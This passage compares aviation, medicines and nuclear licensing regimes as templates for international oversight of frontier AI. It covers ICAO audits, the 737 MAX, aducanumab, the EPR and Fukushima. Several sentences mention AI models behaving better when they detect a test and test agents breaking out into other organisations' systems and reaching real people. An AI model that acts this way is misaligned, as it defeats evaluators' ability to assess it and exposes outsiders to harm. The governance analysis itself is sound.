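The type certificate covers only the design. The manufacturer also needs a production certificate, to show that its factory can keep building the aircraft as designed, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate of airworthiness. If a fault appears in service, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, an order that requires a repair, an inspection or a new procedure. Authorities abroad usually adopt these orders for their own fleets, but they can issue stricter ones.

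### Selling it abroad

If a French airline buys the aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has to approve the type as well. It does this through a process called validation, which avoids repeating years of work. EASA's engineers concentrate on points where European rules differ from American ones, where the design is new, or where similar aircraft have had problems. EASA then issues its own type certificate.

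A bilateral agreement between the United States and the EU, in force since 2011, sets how closely each side's aviation authority checks the other's approvals. The authorities accept some simple approvals, such as those for many standard parts, without technical review. A new airliner gets a limited technical review. Even after decades of working together, the two authorities rely on each other's work when the stakes are high but don't accept its results automatically.

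### The Chicago Convention

These agreements rest on the Chicago Convention of 1944 (English text in FCDO, 1953). The convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency, which adopts minimum standards for airworthiness, pilots' licences, air traffic control and much else.

Under Article 33, a country must recognise a certificate of airworthiness issued by an aircraft's country of registration if the requirements behind it are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. Sofema Aviation Services' *Article 33 of the Chicago Convention* explains that this spares an aircraft from needing a new certificate for every country it flies into or over.

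Article 33 requires a country to accept foreign certificates only for aircraft registered abroad. Under Article 31, the country of registration has to issue or validate an aircraft's certificate. A French airline's jet can land in New York on its French papers, but if an American airline buys the jet and registers it at home, the FAA has to certify it. A frontier model is more like the second jet, because customers in each country use it as their own and it stays in use there. Article 33, which may seem the most attractive part of the Convention for AI, therefore covers an easier case than the one frontier models present.

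Countries may depart from ICAO's standards, but Article 38 requires them to notify ICAO immediately, and ICAO then tells all the others. If an aircraft fell short of an international standard when it was certified, its certificate must list every shortfall, and it may fly abroad only with the permission of the countries it enters. These provisions let countries disagree openly, as long as officials record and report the differences. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* finds that only a little over 60% of audited countries have an effective system for identifying and reporting their differences from the standards.

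### ICAO audits countries

ICAO audits governments to check whether they can do the certifying and inspecting expected of them under the Convention, but it does not certify aircraft itself.

ICAO's auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. The questions cover eight "critical elements" of a safety system, including laws, qualified staff, licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers. Auditors mark questions about aircraft design as "not applicable" for a country that designs no aircraft, so a 90% score for that country does not show whether its officials could certify an airliner. Anyone can compare countries in ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*.

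At the end of 2024, the world average audit score was 67.71% according to ICAO (2025) and 68.67% according to its longer report on the audits. Countries scored highest on primary legislation (78.3%) and lowest on resolving safety problems (57.1%), and they scored 63.2% on qualified technical staff. Passing an aviation law seems much easier than hiring people who can enforce it, and countries will probably have the same problem with AI laws.

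ICAO carried out 36 full audits in the three years to 2024. At that rate, auditing all 193 members would take about 16 years. Shorter checks fill some of the gap. Omobola reports that one of these, a validation mission in 2026, raised Nigeria's score from 70.23% to 91.45%. Such missions check whether a country has fixed earlier failings, so they are more likely to raise a score than to lower it. Countries can also ask to postpone. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 activities and seven postponements in 2025. The programme's new head sees a need to explore time limits on old results, but ICAO has not yet decided on any.

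It is hard to know how much the audits have improved safety. Fatal accidents have fallen since the programme began in 1999 despite heavier traffic, but ICAO acknowledges that better technology and other safety work contributed. The audit scores are only mildly encouraging. When ICAO compared countries' successive audits over ten years, 50 scores had risen by an average of about 21 points and 39 had fallen by an average of about 15.

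### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX tested nearly every part of this system. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months: Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019).

#### What the FAA did not know

The best account of the 737 MAX's certification is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up the Review after the second crash as a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of China and the EU.

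Boeing applied in June 2012 to have the MAX approved as a change to the existing 737, a design first certified in 1967. American rules allow this and require the manufacturer to reassess only the parts it changes and the areas they affect, while the rest can keep its earlier approval. The panel found that the FAA had followed the rules, but that the rules worked for separate changes and did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how crews would cope.

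One of the changes was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns and later adapted it to low speeds, where it acted much more aggressively, but some certification documents still described the earlier design. The first two safety issues that FAA (2021) lists in its own review are that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that it could reset and repeat its commands. A faulty sensor could therefore cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

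The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand the technology. The FAA says that it has "never allowed companies to police themselves" and that it stays directly involved in certifying new and novel features. That is hard to reconcile with what happened to MCAS. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of the function and was too little involved to judge Boeing's proposed certification work independently. The FAA office that supervised Boeing was short of specialists, and there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who handled the approvals.

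The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft manual for flight crews during certification. As a result, the FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of the function and could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would act immediately to correct strong forces on the controls, but the crews in the two accidents did not respond as assumed.

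This assumption also weakens the one-in-a-billion target, which applies only to failures that engineers classify as catastrophic. If engineers assume that pilots will always correct an MCAS failure within seconds, the failure looks much less serious, so an aircraft can be dangerous even when the arithmetic is right.

#### Who grounded it, and when

After the first crash, the FAA ordered operators to add a procedure to the flight manual, and the aircraft kept flying. After the second, other countries stopped flights before the FAA, the lead authority, did. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, and Indonesia followed the same day. On 12 March, Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and then EASA suspended flights, while the FAA still said it had no basis for doing so. Canada followed on 13 March, and the FAA grounded the aircraft a few hours later, citing new satellite data and evidence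 from the crash site.

The first countries to ground the aircraft knew less about it than the FAA did. They could act because each kept the legal power to stop flights in its own airspace, whatever certificates the aircraft carried.

Their return decisions were separate too:

| Authority | Stopped flights | Cleared the modified aircraft | Notable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | New software that compares two sensors, wiring changes, simulator training |
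| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 | Also let pilots disable a false stall warning that shakes the controls |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | Also let pilots stop the false warning, and barred the autopilot from certain high-precision approaches |
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | Had asked for clear findings on both crashes as well as design changes and training |

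Although the conditions overlapped a great deal, the extra reviews added a point that the American conditions had not covered in the same way. Canada and the EU both wanted pilots to be able to silence a distracting false alarm.

#### The repairs to the system

The panel thought delegation could be safe with adequate supervision and did not recommend ending it. It wanted more experienced FAA staff, and protection for Boeing's delegates when they speak to the FAA. More fundamentally, it questioned a process built around compliance, because a complex aircraft can meet every written rule and still be unsafe. Its recommendations have some limits, because they came from individual members and did not need unanimous support, and because the FAA had asked the panel to review only the flight control system.

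Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without the pilots' command. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and companies face penalties for interfering with these employees. The FAA must also check the assumptions about human behaviour behind critical design features before it delegates the finding that a design complies.

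### What AI could borrow

The easiest part of the aviation system to copy is a set of minimum standards with a duty to declare differences. In the Kestrel example, Country A tested with a tenth of the tokens that its neighbours allowed. Under a rule like Article 38, A would have had to tell them so in advance, and their officials would have known not to rely much on its clearance.

A lead authority would also save work, but only if it had the powers that a lead authority has in aviation. Most developers of closed frontier models are American, so the United States is the obvious lead, but CAISI cannot refuse a release and the NSA's benchmark is classified. A validating authority needs to see the lead's methods and evidence to choose what to recheck. It also needs its own engineers, as EASA has, because the MAX showed that a respected lead can badly misjudge a product. For the same reason,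 a government that relies on developers' own evaluations has to employ enough specialists to notice when a developer changes a model without updating the paperwork.

Audits of states might work better for AI than they do for aviation. ICAO has 193 member states to audit, but only a dozen or so government bodies test frontier models, so auditors could visit each body every year. Such auditors could have asked UK AISI about its network controls before its test agents reached real people in July 2026. But an audit score is a poor guide to any particular product. ICAO's auditors check whether a country has a process for supervising its delegates, and a country could pass that check while its regulator still misunderstood a system like MCAS.

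Article 26 of the Convention would also be useful for AI. It requires the country where a serious accident happens to open an inquiry, and lets the country where the aircraft is registered send observers. AI has no equivalent, although agents have already broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Even in aviation, though, accident investigation is the area where countries score lowest in ICAO's audits, at about 56%.

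*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites ICAO as one model for AI but cautions against simply copying existing institutions. The largest obstacle to applying aviation's approach to AI is time. The 737 MAX, a modified version of an old aircraft, took almost five years to certify, whereas UK AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. An airliner's design also stays fairly stable for decades, but a frontier model's abilities can change while its name stays the same, as the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview showed. It was hard to assess the combined effect of a few changes to a 737, even though engineers could list the parts they had altered. When a developer trains a model further, nobody can reliably list the abilities left unaffected.

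The one-in-a-billion target does not transfer to frontier models either. Engineers know how often a sensor fails because thousands of identical sensors have flown for years. Frontier models have no comparable record and, unlike sensors, may behave better when they detect a test. The chance of harm also depends on attackers who change their methods after each defence, so a probability calculated before release could be out of date within a week.

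AI models are easier to withdraw than aircraft, but only if they are closed, meaning they run on the developer's computers. Grounding the MAX meant stopping hundreds of aircraft at airports around the world, whereas Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all their users in one evening.

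## How medicines regulators share evidence and decide separately

Medicines regulators tend to work from the same evidence, sometimes at the same time, and then make their own decisions, whereas aviation authorities usually start from another authority's finished approval and recheck parts of it. Medicines regulators have found several ways to avoid repeating work and have measured some of the savings. They sometimes disagree about the same trials, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) did in 2021 over a drug for Alzheimer's disease.

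### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company, known as the sponsor, first tests a promising compound in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people in the United States, the sponsor sends its results and trial plans to the FDA, which has 30 days to review them, according to UF Biotility, a training programme at the University of Florida. An ethics committee must also approve the trial.

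The sponsor then tests the drug in more people at each stage. Phase 1 trials look for safe doses, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works in patients. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, using an endpoint chosen in advance, such as survival. The law firm Daeryun Law gives typical sizes of up to 100 people in phase 1, 100 to 300 in phase 2, and 1,000 to 3,000 or more in phase 3. Getting from early laboratory discovery to approval takes an estimated 8.5 years on average, according to the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research.

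The sponsor designs and pays for the studies. It also pays the FDA a fee, about $4.3 million for most new drugs in fiscal year 2025. AI developers likewise pay for most tests of their own models, but a drug regulator can see the company's data and refuse its product. The FDA's statisticians often reanalyse results patient by patient. Its inspectors visit factories, the doctors who run trials, ethics committees and sponsors, according to the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*.

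The FDA decides whether to approve a drug for the American market. In the EU, an EMA committee gives a scientific opinion and the European Commission grants the marketing authorisation, the legal permission to sell the drug.

Monitoring continues after approval because trials miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 trial participants has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. American companies must report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days, and regulators can demand further studies, change the label or stop sales. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a later trial found that it increased heart attacks and strokes.

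### One application file for many regulators

Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States founded the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) in 1990 to agree on technical rules. Its guidelines cover, for example, how to run a trial and how to test whether a drug stays stable in storage. They have legal force only where a regulator adopts them.

ICH's Common Technical Document, agreed in 2000, gives applications the same structure in every participating country. Module 1 contains the forms and other material specific to each country, and Module 2 summarises the evidence. Modules 3 to 5 contain the evidence itself, on manufacturing, laboratory and animal studies, and human trials. A company can therefore reuse most of the file when applying to the American and Japanese regulators and the EMA.

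ICH had 25 members and 43 observers in June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). To join, a national regulator has to implement at least three guidelines, which SBE News (2025) says cover stability testing, making active ingredients and running trials properly. Regulators can therefore join before they have adopted every ICH guideline.

Regulators that use a common file can still have different requirements. In *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*, Skerritt, Mayer and Francer (2025) note that some regulators demand much more manufacturing data than others, and that companies sometimes avoid joint reviews for this reason. Still, a common file is probably the easiest part of the medicines system to copy. An AI version could record the test conditions and the result of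 every attempt. With such a file, Country A's officials in the Kestrel example could have seen why Country B's results differed from their own.

### Accepting each other's factory inspections

The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but never fully implemented the agreement, and amended it in 2017. Before accepting European inspections, the FDA assessed whether each country's inspectors worked to a standard similar to its own. From 2014 its experts went to Europe to observe audits of all 28 national inspectorates, as Abdoo (2019) recounts in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*. They also checked for conflicts of interest and arranged to exchange confidential reports. The FDA accepted the last of the 28 for human medicines in July 2019.

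EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) sets out the current terms. Each side generally avoids repeating the other's inspections but may inspect in the other's territory at any time. Importers of American medicines into the EU need not repeat batch tests that the manufacturer has already done in the United States. Since October 2025, European authorities may also rely, case by case, on FDA inspections in other countries. The agreement does not yet cover human vaccines or advanced therapies such as gene therapy.

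By December 2019, the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' reports. The later savings are harder to work out. In its report to Congress, the FDA counts 393 foreign inspections that it recognised in fiscal year 2025, 368 of them listed under the EU. But its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*, which covers a narrower range of products, counts only 61 partner inspections alongside 1,248 of the FDA's own, and another 69 that helped it assess pending applications. Neither count shows how many trips the FDA would otherwise have made. An industry survey for 2023, summarised in *More FDA Inspections again*, found that about three quarters of the FDA's inspections in the EU were of a kind the agreement covers, so much duplication remained.

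The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), founded in 1995, is a looser arrangement with 57 participating authorities. Its members share a guide to good manufacturing and train inspectors together. They assess applicants and regularly reassess members against the same checklist. PIC/S (2026) describes the scheme as legally non-binding, unlike the 1970 treaty it grew out of, which provides for mutual recognition of inspections. Members can therefore learn to trust each other's inspectors without first promising to accept their findings.

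### Reviewing the same drug together

Project Orbis, which the FDA's cancer centre started in May 2019, lets several regulators review a cancer drug in parallel. The FDA's eight partners are the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to the FDA's *Project Orbis*. The drug's sponsor chooses which partners to apply to and signs a letter allowing the regulators to exchange its confidential data.

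How closely the FDA and a partner regulator work together depends on when the partner receives its application. In type A, the partner receives it within a month of the FDA, and in type B, later. In both types, the partner can join multi-country meetings and attend the FDA's review meetings. In type C, the partner gets the FDA's reviews but does not join the multi-country meetings. Skerritt and colleagues report that type C is the most common, which means much of Orbis is information-sharing. The FDA keeps to its normal timetable and can approve a drug while the sponsor is still answering another country's questions.

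The Access Consortium divides the work of reviewing a medicine among the regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and, since 2020, the United Kingdom. Each main evidence module typically goes to one regulator, and the others check its assessment. The regulators agree on a single list of questions for the sponsor, and then each decides for itself whether to approve the medicine. By the end of 2023 they had approved 60 new active substances this way.

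Skerritt and colleagues, some of whom work for the drug company Eli Lilly, bring together median times for both schemes, compared with medicines outside them:

| Country | Access: applications arrived earlier by | Access: review shorter by | Orbis: applications arrived earlier by | Orbis: review shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 374 days | 27 days | 395 days | 23 days longer |
| Canada | 272 days | 5 days | 165 days | 77 days |
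| Singapore | 347 days | 86 days | 39 days | 94 days |
| Switzerland | 257 days | 102 days | 233 days | 120 days |

In most rows, more time was saved before the review began than during it, because companies applied to the smaller countries sooner after applying to the FDA. The schemes may not account for all of the time saved. Orbis takes drugs that qualify for the FDA's priority review, and companies might have hurried to sell those anyway.

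Swissmedic's *Project Orbis* (2024) covers applications to the Swiss regulator from 2020 and 2021. It reports that 31 Orbis applications were submitted a median of 33 days after the FDA application, compared with 168 days for 41 others, and that their review took 235.5 days, compared with 314. For new active substances, the Swiss decision matched the FDA's in 88% of Orbis cases and 82% of the rest, so the two regulators disagreed on about one new substance in eight even when they worked together.

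The savings would be different for AI, because frontier models usually reach smaller markets without delay and a joint review could not bring them there a year sooner. But it could spare several governments from each building a simulated network, and the Access method of assigning each part of the evidence to one team seems well suited to that. However, the consortium's members found this method too slow for COVID-19 products and shared information instead.

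### When a regulator cannot do the whole review

Many countries have too few specialists to review every new medicine. The World Health Organization (WHO) helps them through prequalification, which it has run for medicines since 2001. WHO's experts assess a manufacturer's file and inspect its factories, concentrating on drugs for diseases such as HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. UN agencies use the list of prequalified medicines to decide what to buy.

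Prequalification does not authorise a medicine anywhere. But if the manufacturer agrees, WHO can give its full assessment and inspection reports to a national regulator, which aims to decide within 90 days. The regulator can then concentrate on local questions, such as whether the medicine stays stable in a hot climate.

Countries also rely on other countries' regulators and need a way to choose them. For years WHO used the term "stringent regulatory authority", which it tied to ICH membership. Membership became a poor guide as ICH admitted more countries, and Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'* reports that the expansion led WHO to reconsider the term. WHO now assesses each regulator's performance and lists it for particular functions, so it could list a regulator for inspections but not for reviewing trials. Singapore, South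 Korea and Switzerland became the first WHO-listed authorities in October 2023, and the FDA and the European regulators followed in May 2024. The same caution would apply to AI, because membership of the Network shows that a government takes part in joint work but not that its institute can test a model well.

To rely on another regulator's assessment, a regulator needs to see the reasoning behind it. According to Skerritt and colleagues, the EMA has become the main source of assessments partly because other countries struggle to get unredacted reports from the FDA and translated ones from Japan. The NSA's classified AI benchmark would create a similar but much worse access problem.

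A few countries go further and accept the foreign decision itself. The UK's fastest recognition route takes 60 days, but it excludes drugs that are the first of their kind and cell and tissue therapies. Frontier models resemble the excluded products more than ordinary drugs, which makes the route harder to copy for AI.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its developer, Biogen, ran two identically designed phase 3 trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,640 patients each. In March 2019 the company stopped both because an interim analysis predicted they would fail.

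Biogen then analysed a larger set of results. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In ENGAGE, the high dose did not help. Biogen argued that the trials differed because more EMERGE patients had received the full dose for long enough. This was plausible, but the company had found the explanation after seeing the results. In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted on whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. None voted yes, ten voted no and one was uncertain.

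On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, through accelerated approval. For serious diseases, American law lets the agency rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The FDA used the reduction in plaque as the surrogate, which both trials had shown clearly, and required Biogen to run another trial to confirm the benefit.

In December 2021 the EMA's committee reviewed largely the same trials and recommended refusal. It found that the link between reducing plaque and improving health had not been established, and that the two trials had conflicting results. It was also concerned about swelling and bleeding in the brain, which scans had found in about 40% of patients on the high dose. Biogen withdrew its European application in April 2022, before the Commission made a final decision, and announced in January 2024 that it would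 stop selling the drug.

The two regulators agreed that aducanumab removed plaque, so better measurements of plaque would not have settled their disagreement. They differed over how strongly that finding suggested a benefit to patients and what their rules let them do with it. Suppose both had put the chance that removing plaque slows the disease at 60%. A regulator that may approve a drug on a "reasonably likely" benefit could approve it and ask for more evidence later, while one that must first find that benefits outweigh risks could refuse.

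Different laws do not explain the whole disagreement. A congressional investigation later criticised the FDA for irregularities in how its staff had worked with Biogen. European reviewers could reach their own conclusion because they had the trial results, not just the American approval. If countries agreed to share only whether an AI model had passed or failed an evaluation, they would lose this check on each other's decisions.

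### An "FDA for AI"

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. This kind of proposal, often called an "FDA for AI", would require a developer to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it, first to a small group and then more widely, and to keep reporting problems afterwards.

Parts of this already exist. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before its broad launch, and California requires developers to report safety incidents. But no American rule specifies what a developer must learn from a limited release before widening it. Government testers now mostly have to find evidence of danger and persuade someone to act. Under an FDA-style law, the developer would have to produce evidence of safety, and missing evidence would be a reason to delay wider release.

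Critics object that review would be far too slow. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, or six with priority review, and a frontier model may have several successors by then. Delay also harms others, such as companies that could have used the model to fix their software before an attack.

The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, 21 days after the companies applied. The review was quick because the FDA had published months earlier what the trials needed to show, and tens of thousands of volunteers had already taken part. UK AISI's short test of GPT-6.2 Astra also depended on months of preparation. An AI regulator could probably decide within weeks if it prepared its tests in advance and reviewed only models above a capability threshold.

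The lack of agreed endpoints is a harder problem. A cancer trial can count how many patients survive, but the AI harms that most worry governments are rare, and nobody can ethically run a trial to see whether a model causes one. Staged release helps less than it seems to. If 300,000 early users caused no disaster, the true rate could still be about one in 100,000 users, or 1,000 disasters among 100 million. This also assumes that early users resemble later ones, but carefully chosen partners are unlikely to include many criminals. An AI-assisted attack could also harm people who never used the model, whereas trial volunteers accept the risk to themselves.

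One reply is that medicine did not begin with good endpoints either. American law did not require proof that drugs work until 1962, and regulators developed many of their methods afterwards, partly because companies needed to know what would satisfy them. An AI regulator could start with surrogates, such as whether a model can take over a simulated company network. Aducanumab shows the weakness of this approach, since people can agree on what a surrogate measured without knowing whether it predicts the outcome that matters. Such tests could therefore justify extra safeguards or a delay more easily than a finding that a model is safe.

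The last objection is that models change after release, whereas a drug's compound should stay the same. Drug companies already need approval for major changes to how they make a medicine and for any new use on the label. For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA can also approve a plan in advance that sets out which changes the manufacturer may make and how it must test them. This works for software with a single purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose model would not know what to retest. Approval would therefore have to apply to a particular version and lapse after a substantial change. If the regulator repeated the full ten-month review each time, it would soon be approving models that were no longer in use.

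## How nuclear power combines national licensing with international review

An "FDA for AI" would be a national regulator. Many people have also called for an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. The comparison causes confusion because the IAEA has different roles in two separate systems. In nuclear safety, which aims to prevent accidents, national regulators license the power plants, and the IAEA writes standards and gives advice. In nuclear safeguards, which aim to stop countries from diverting material to weapons, the IAEA sends its own inspectors.

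| | Safety | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Could this plant harm people by accident? | Is all the nuclear material still in peaceful use? |
| Who judges | National regulator | IAEA |
| What they examine | Designs, hazards, staff, procedures | Quantities of uranium and plutonium, and the sites that hold them |
| IAEA's access | By invitation | Under a binding agreement |
| If something is wrong | The regulator can stop the plant; the IAEA can only recommend | The IAEA's board can report the country to the UN Security Council |

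### Licensing in stages

Nuclear regulators spread their approval of a plant over several decisions. The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* describes the Japanese procedure before 2011. An operator first needed a licence to establish a reactor. It then needed approval for the design and construction methods, an inspection before start-up, and approval of its operating safety programme. The regulator could therefore object before the operator poured concrete or loaded fuel. Inspections continued throughout the plant's life, and the law also covered dismantling.

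Most AI rules apply only once a model is released. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests requiring developers to show that a large training run is acceptably safe before they start it. This would be harder than licensing a reactor, because engineers know fairly well what a reactor will do before they build it. Belfield accepts that people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release, so an early AI licence would mostly have to cover security and the plans for testing.

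In many countries the operator supports its application with a safety case, a structured argument that the plant is safe enough for a stated use. The Health and Safety Executive, then Britain's nuclear regulator, assessed the EPR, a new French reactor, under the headings "claims", "argument" and "evidence". For example, an operator might claim that its reactor will always shut down if a pump fails. It would argue that either of two independent systems can shut the reactor down, and offer test results and drawings as evidence. If the regulator finds that both systems depend on the same cable, the argument fails, even though each system passed its own test.

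A safety case could help with AI because the developer would have to explain why a test score is evidence of safety. Suppose Kestrel's developer claims that the model cannot take over a company network because it failed in ten attempts. An assessor would ask whether the testers gave the model enough tokens, which Country A did not ask. But a developer can write a persuasive case for a bad conclusion, so the assessor has to know enough to find the weak step in the argument.

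### One reactor, three regulators

The EPR's safety case relied on one set of computers to run the reactor in normal conditions and another to take over if something went wrong. The two were so closely interconnected that a single fault might have affected both.

On 2 November 2009, the nuclear regulators of Finland, Britain and France (ASN) said jointly that the original design of the EPR reactor broke the principle that safety systems should be independent of control systems (ASN, *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor*, 2009). They said that the manufacturer, Areva, and the plants' prospective operators had agreed to change the design. Finland's regulator had first raised questions in December 2008, Britain's had noted the seriousness of the issue in April 2009, and France's had followed in October, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*.

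The regulators agreed on the problem but did not specify a solution. In its statement, ASN said it expected similar changes in each country, "although not necessarily identical", and that backup safety systems, for example, might differ. Each regulator continued to assess its own version of the reactor. World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator* reports that HSE later closed the issue for Britain with its own letter to the companies. A wider group of regulators, working through the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, extended the common position to other parts of the control systems and recorded where its members still differed.

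The joint finding was a modest kind of harmonisation, but it gave Areva one clear message instead of three slightly different ones. The case also shows that the timing of a review matters. Changes were harder in Finland and France, which were already building their reactors, than in Britain, where the regulator wanted the studies complete before construction began. AI testers could quite easily publish a similar joint finding about a model, provided they had tested similar versions and the developer let them share their findings with each other.

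### Standards and reviews between countries

The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* describes three levels of IAEA safety standards: Safety Fundamentals, Safety Requirements and Safety Guides. The standards bind the agency's own operations and the projects it assists, but they bind other plants only in countries that adopt them. The IAEA describes the wider safety regime as cooperative and as preserving states' "sovereignty, authority and ultimate responsibilities".

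The standards are still useful for comparison. The version in force in 2007 listed 14 powers that a nuclear regulator should have, including the power to enter a site at any time, obtain even proprietary information, suspend a licence, and tell the public its opinions independently. UK AISI has only the last of these four powers, while the EU's regulators come closer to the full set.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994, is binding, but its obligations are general. Each member normally reports every three years on how it meets them. The other members read the report, send written questions and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. The convention has no inspectors and no penalties, so a country that gives poor answers mainly risks embarrassment.

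A country can invite the IAEA to review its nuclear regulator through the Integrated Regulatory Review Service. The regulator first assesses itself against the IAEA's standards. A team made up largely of senior regulators from other countries then reads its documents, interviews its staff and watches an inspection. The team makes recommendations and suggestions, and lists good practices for others to copy. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) calls the service "neither an inspection nor an audit" and warns against comparing the number of recommendations between countries, whereas ICAO publishes scores that anyone can compare.

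Plant operators also review each other. American companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and operators worldwide founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after Chernobyl. Both send teams, including experienced staff from other plants, to observe work at a plant and report to its management. The detailed reports are confidential, which encourages frankness but prevents the public from checking them. INPO also grades plants, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

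Nuclear operators cooperate partly because one accident can lead governments to close everyone's plants. AI developers have a similar interest in preventing a disaster at a rival, but they compete much more directly. A team from OpenAI that spent two weeks inside Anthropic would see valuable trade secrets, so reviewers would probably have to come from outside the competing companies.

### Fukushima as a test of peer review

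In June 2007 ten experts from nine countries, with IAEA staff, spent six days reviewing Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut off the power that cooled its reactors, and three of them melted down.

#### What the reviewers said

Japan's former nuclear regulator, NISA, belonged to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which planned the country's energy supply. Both were part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. The IAEA's standards required a regulator to be "effectively independent" of any body that promotes the technology.

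The 2007 team decided that NISA met this requirement, noting that the law obliged the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion. It suggested only that the law "could" reflect NISA's independence more clearly in future. The team did recommend clarifying how NISA's role differed from that of the Nuclear Safety Commission, which double-checked its licensing work. It also wanted NISA to plan its staffing better and pay more attention to human and organisational causes of accidents.

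Japan could ignore this advice and partly did. *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body* (Morimoto and Sawada, 2021), a translation of a 2011 article, points out that the review had a limited scope and that the government had not yet requested the usual follow-up. A Japanese regulator quoted in *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016) said that the 2007 team had also raised problems with inspections and that Japan never took action.

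NISA did not have the power to make some changes itself, such as moving out of the economy ministry. Nicic (2016), in *The role of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Integrated Regulatory Review Service*, notes that regulators have difficulty with recommendations addressed to their governments.

#### What the inquiries found

In July 2012, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, appointed by Japan's parliament, called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It described the regulators' independence from the operators and from the ministries that promoted nuclear power as "a mockery". It also found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power, so NISA already knew of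 the danger when the foreign reviewers arrived.

The reviewers may have missed how weak NISA was because they relied heavily on its self-assessment, its documents and the laws setting out its duties. Six days is also a short time to learn whether officials are willing to confront a powerful company. The programme examines how a regulator works, so even a very critical team might not have asked how high a wave Fukushima Daiichi could withstand.

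A more specific comparison with the IAEA's standards would have shown that Japan's rules on power failures fell short of them. Morimoto and Sawada explain that Japan's 1977 design guide covered a power failure of only about 30 minutes. After American rules changed in 1988, all American plants became able to cope for more than four hours. Japan considered a similar change but decided that its electricity supply was reliable enough. The IAEA's guidance said that designers should consider a total power failure even where supplies are very reliable. Morimoto and Sawada accept that a stricter rule might not have prevented the accident but think it would have helped the operators respond.

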